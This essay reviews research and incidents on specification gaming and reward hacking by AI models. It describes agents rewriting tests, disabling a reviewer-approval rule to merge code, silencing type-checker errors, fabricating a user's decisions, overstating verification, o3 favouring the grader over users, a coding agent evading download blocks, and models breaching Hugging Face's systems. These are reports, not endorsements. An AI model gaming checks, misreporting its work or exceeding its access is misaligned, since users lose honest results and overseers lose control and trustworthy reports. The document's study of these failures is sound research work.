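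The runs may well not be independent. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. 94 percent cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34 percent did even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 percent of the others. Agents that share their work would therefore tend to produce long stretches with no cheating and occasional outbreaks, which the formula doesn't describe.

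The 0.8 percent rate also doesn't apply to ordinary work, because Gray Swan's scenarios offer loopholes on purpose and many everyday tasks offer none worth taking. If, hypothetically, one ordinary task in 20 had a loophole as tempting as those in the tests, and Astra never cheated otherwise, its rate would be 0.04 percent, and the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be about 4 percent. But everyday work can be harder than a test and may have weaker checks, which would raise the rate.

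### Whether more capable models do it more

The evidence is mixed on whether cheating falls as models improve, so the low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic are not a clear reason to expect the problem to disappear. Rogero reports that in Cursor's study more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, except for Claude models. SpecBench, which tests coding agents on long projects, found that more capable models cheated less overall.

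These results may be compatible. Greater ability helps a model find loopholes, but it also helps the model complete tasks honestly, so it has less need of them. ImpossibleBench removes the second effect because a model can pass its tasks only by cheating. Ability clearly doesn't explain everything. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks, but o3's exploit rate was 11.8 percent and Opus 4.5's was zero. Differences in training seem a more likely cause.

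In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, which means doing what the grader will score highly even when people have asked for something else. They gave o3 further training to teach it what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded. They could then create conflicts between these preferences and rewards. To take an invented example, a model might learn that the user wants a short answer but the grader gives more points for a long one. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader in such conflicts, and increasingly so as its training progressed.

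This makes Gray Swan's results less reassuring. A model that puts the grader ahead of the user will still cheat less if its developers penalise cheating more reliably during training, but it might cheat again where checks appeared weak. Højmark and colleagues tested o3, a model from 2025, so their result can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 also puts the grader first. An exploit rate can't show this either, because a model that puts the user's aim first and one that refrains from cheating only to avoid a penalty could both score 0.8 percent.

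## Whether it happens in training and everyday use

Gray Swan deliberately builds loopholes into its scenarios, so its scores can't settle whether specification gaming occurs in real use. Better evidence comes from settings that weren't designed to test for cheating, such as developers' own training runs. Behavior rewarded in training can carry over into the finished product.

### Training runs

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the best-known study of what reward hacking does to a model during training. The researchers first gave a language model knowledge of particular hacks, through specially written documents or hints in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to those hacks. The model learned to use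 them, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) mentions reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety research. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

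Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment at Redwood Research, a safety research group, with the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems to expect wrong answers. The model's instructions included hints about ways to pass anyway, such as ending the program before any test could run. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end, in the runs where the model had learned to hack, it did so nearly 100 percent of the time.

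Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack. In one of the scenarios used to measure it, the model worked as a trading assistant at an investment firm. It learned from emails that the firm would expand its trading programme if one more human manager turned out to have broken the rules, and it could invent a violation. In some training runs, the model never learned to hack, and its misalignment scores didn't rise. Those runs used the same kind of training, which suggests that the hacking caused the change.

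Both teams then told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts stated that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed very close to those of models that had not. Jose and Stastny suggest that misalignment spreads from hacking because the model already associates reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, and the prompt seems to interrupt that association. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this the most reliable remedy they tried.

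The prompt may not work everywhere. Golechha and colleagues, in another replication that Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model the same idea before training, using about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. The resulting model described hacking favorably when asked about it, but after learning to hack it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Even where the prompt works, it limits what hacking leads to but does not prevent the hacking itself.

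The researchers supplied the hacks in both studies, so neither is strong evidence of how often models find loopholes by themselves. This matters less for what the studies were designed to measure, which is what happens to a model once it has learned to exploit a loophole. Evidence that models find loopholes unaided has to come from training runs in which the developers were trying to prevent hacking.

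*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a case that arose while training a coding agent to repair real faults in software from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Qwen team rewarded the agent for completing the repair. As in SWE-bench, copies of the software can contain the maintainers' own later repairs, so the team removed the links and labels that led to them.

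Later in training, the agent found new ways to get the same answers. It tried to reconnect its copy of the software to GitHub or download the project's history again. The agent needed the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team couldn't cut off access. The team blocked any command that combined a link to a repository with one of several words used for network access, and had the system tell the agent that the action was prohibited. After inspecting records of the agent's work by hand, the team reported that the hacking was "effectively eliminated".

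The second repair seems to have worked, which partly supports the sceptic's view of patching. But the first repair had failed, and the team found out only because the agent got around it. The blocking rule also matches particular words, so it might miss a copy of the answer on another site. The team gives no rate for the behaviour. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar discovery by another developer, whose experimental model increasingly searched for future versions of the code as training went on. That developer removed the leak and reports no hacking in its finished model.

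### Products and published results

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case of a gamed proxy reaching the public. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the reward it used in training. These ratings are a proxy for whether an answer helped. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the updated model tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the ratings, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

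OpenAI had tested the update before release, as Pinker says engineers do with AI, but the tests favoured the wrong decision. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and decided to go ahead. The user trial couldn't have been much of a safeguard, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem.

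OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had seen from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

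A sillier case took much longer to trace. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check those words too. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release. The rise didn't seem alarming, so the company left it alone until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

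The goblins came from a reward for playful style that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

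OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality as in answers with it. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which made the habit stronger. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins. This habit was harmless, but the same process could spread one that is harder to notice.

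Specification gaming has also distorted published research. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system improved these programs by evolutionary search, using measured speed and a correctness check as the proxy for a useful program. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that some programs ran up to 381 times as fast as the standard version.

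Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, recounts that a Twitter user examined some of the programs and saw that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. In a number of cases this let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana confirmed the exploit in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company apologised to readers, promised a revised paper and said that the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

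In the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from the same benchmark. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with loopholes. Some of the programs that exploited loopholes had appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast. The researchers also built a stricter benchmark that tests each program under varied conditions. The system did produce some real improvements, but the original results greatly exaggerated them.

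### Coding agents at work

None of these cases gives a rate for ordinary use. The closest thing to one is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), in which the research organisation Transluce examined about 8,600 real sessions of people working with coding agents. Some sessions were Transluce's own, and the rest came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work logged. These volunteers may not be typical, and much commercial programming happens in private.

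One of the two behaviours Transluce looked for was overselling, which it defined as giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supported. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, collected the agent's statements about what it had done and compared each with the record of its actions. For example, if the agent wrote that all tests had passed, the judge looked for a test run and read the result. A statement counted as overselling if the record contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never checked. The judge didn't flag a claim if the agent admitted the specific gap in the same message, but it did if the agent only corrected the claim later.

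The other behaviour, monitor evasion, meant weakening or skipping a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. For either behaviour, the judge rated a case severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe rating and could overturn it.

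| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The gap between the rows shows how much the rate depends on who is using the agent and for what. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit code review rules that the agent could break. Without those cases, the severe rate would be closer to 1 percent. More than three quarters of the SWE-chat sessions involved a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. If newer models cheat as rarely in real work as some do in Gray Swan's tests, the current rates could be much lower.

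The figures also cover more than specification gaming. One agent had to deal with type errors, a kind of fault that a checking program finds in code. It considered fixing them all, then wrote a loop that went through the files in two directories and added a line to each that made the checker ignore the errors. This is plainly specification gaming, since the check would pass and the errors would remain. Loosening a test until faulty code passes is also specification gaming.

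Other cases of monitor evasion are closer to simple disobedience. In one, an agent removed the rule that required a reviewer's approval, merged its code into the main version of a project and then restored the rule. It had switched off the requirement rather than finding a way to satisfy it on paper. Transluce also counts cases where agents skip automatic checks, apparently out of habit, before any check has flagged a problem.

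Overselling is just as mixed. One agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the user's decisions in a file. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and saved the answers as the user's decisions. This counts as gaming because the agent produced the required document without the decisions it was meant to record. Another agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a sign-in screen. It had written the link itself and had some reason to think it was there, so this looks more like carelessness. The judge's instructions didn't require any intention to mislead.

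So neither 34.7 nor 14.7 percent is an exploit rate, and Transluce doesn't report how many flagged sessions involved gaming in the stricter sense. The study does show that some did, in work that people wanted done and where no researcher had planted loopholes.

### Caught, and mostly harmless

People caught these cases, and most did little harm. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, Qwen's team blocked the downloads, and Sakana's mistake mainly embarrassed the company. This is a good reason not to treat every instance of specification gaming as a disaster, but it only concerns severity. Removing gaming from a product quickly doesn't show that it stays out of real use, because it had already reached the product.

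The harm hasn't always been small. During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that attempts to cheat on the evaluation were a primary cause of the break-in.

The known cases are also only the ones that somebody noticed. Undetected cases can't be counted, and there may be few of them, but some of the known ones were nearly missed. Sakana published its results before an outsider read the code, and OpenAI took months to trace an unusual word that its own staff were seeing. Transluce found that agents that misled users by leaving something out were harder to catch than agents that did something wrong, because a judge had to check the whole session to see what was missing. OpenAI learned that complex cheating had been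 increasing during one of its training runs only when it reviewed the records with better monitoring after the July incident.
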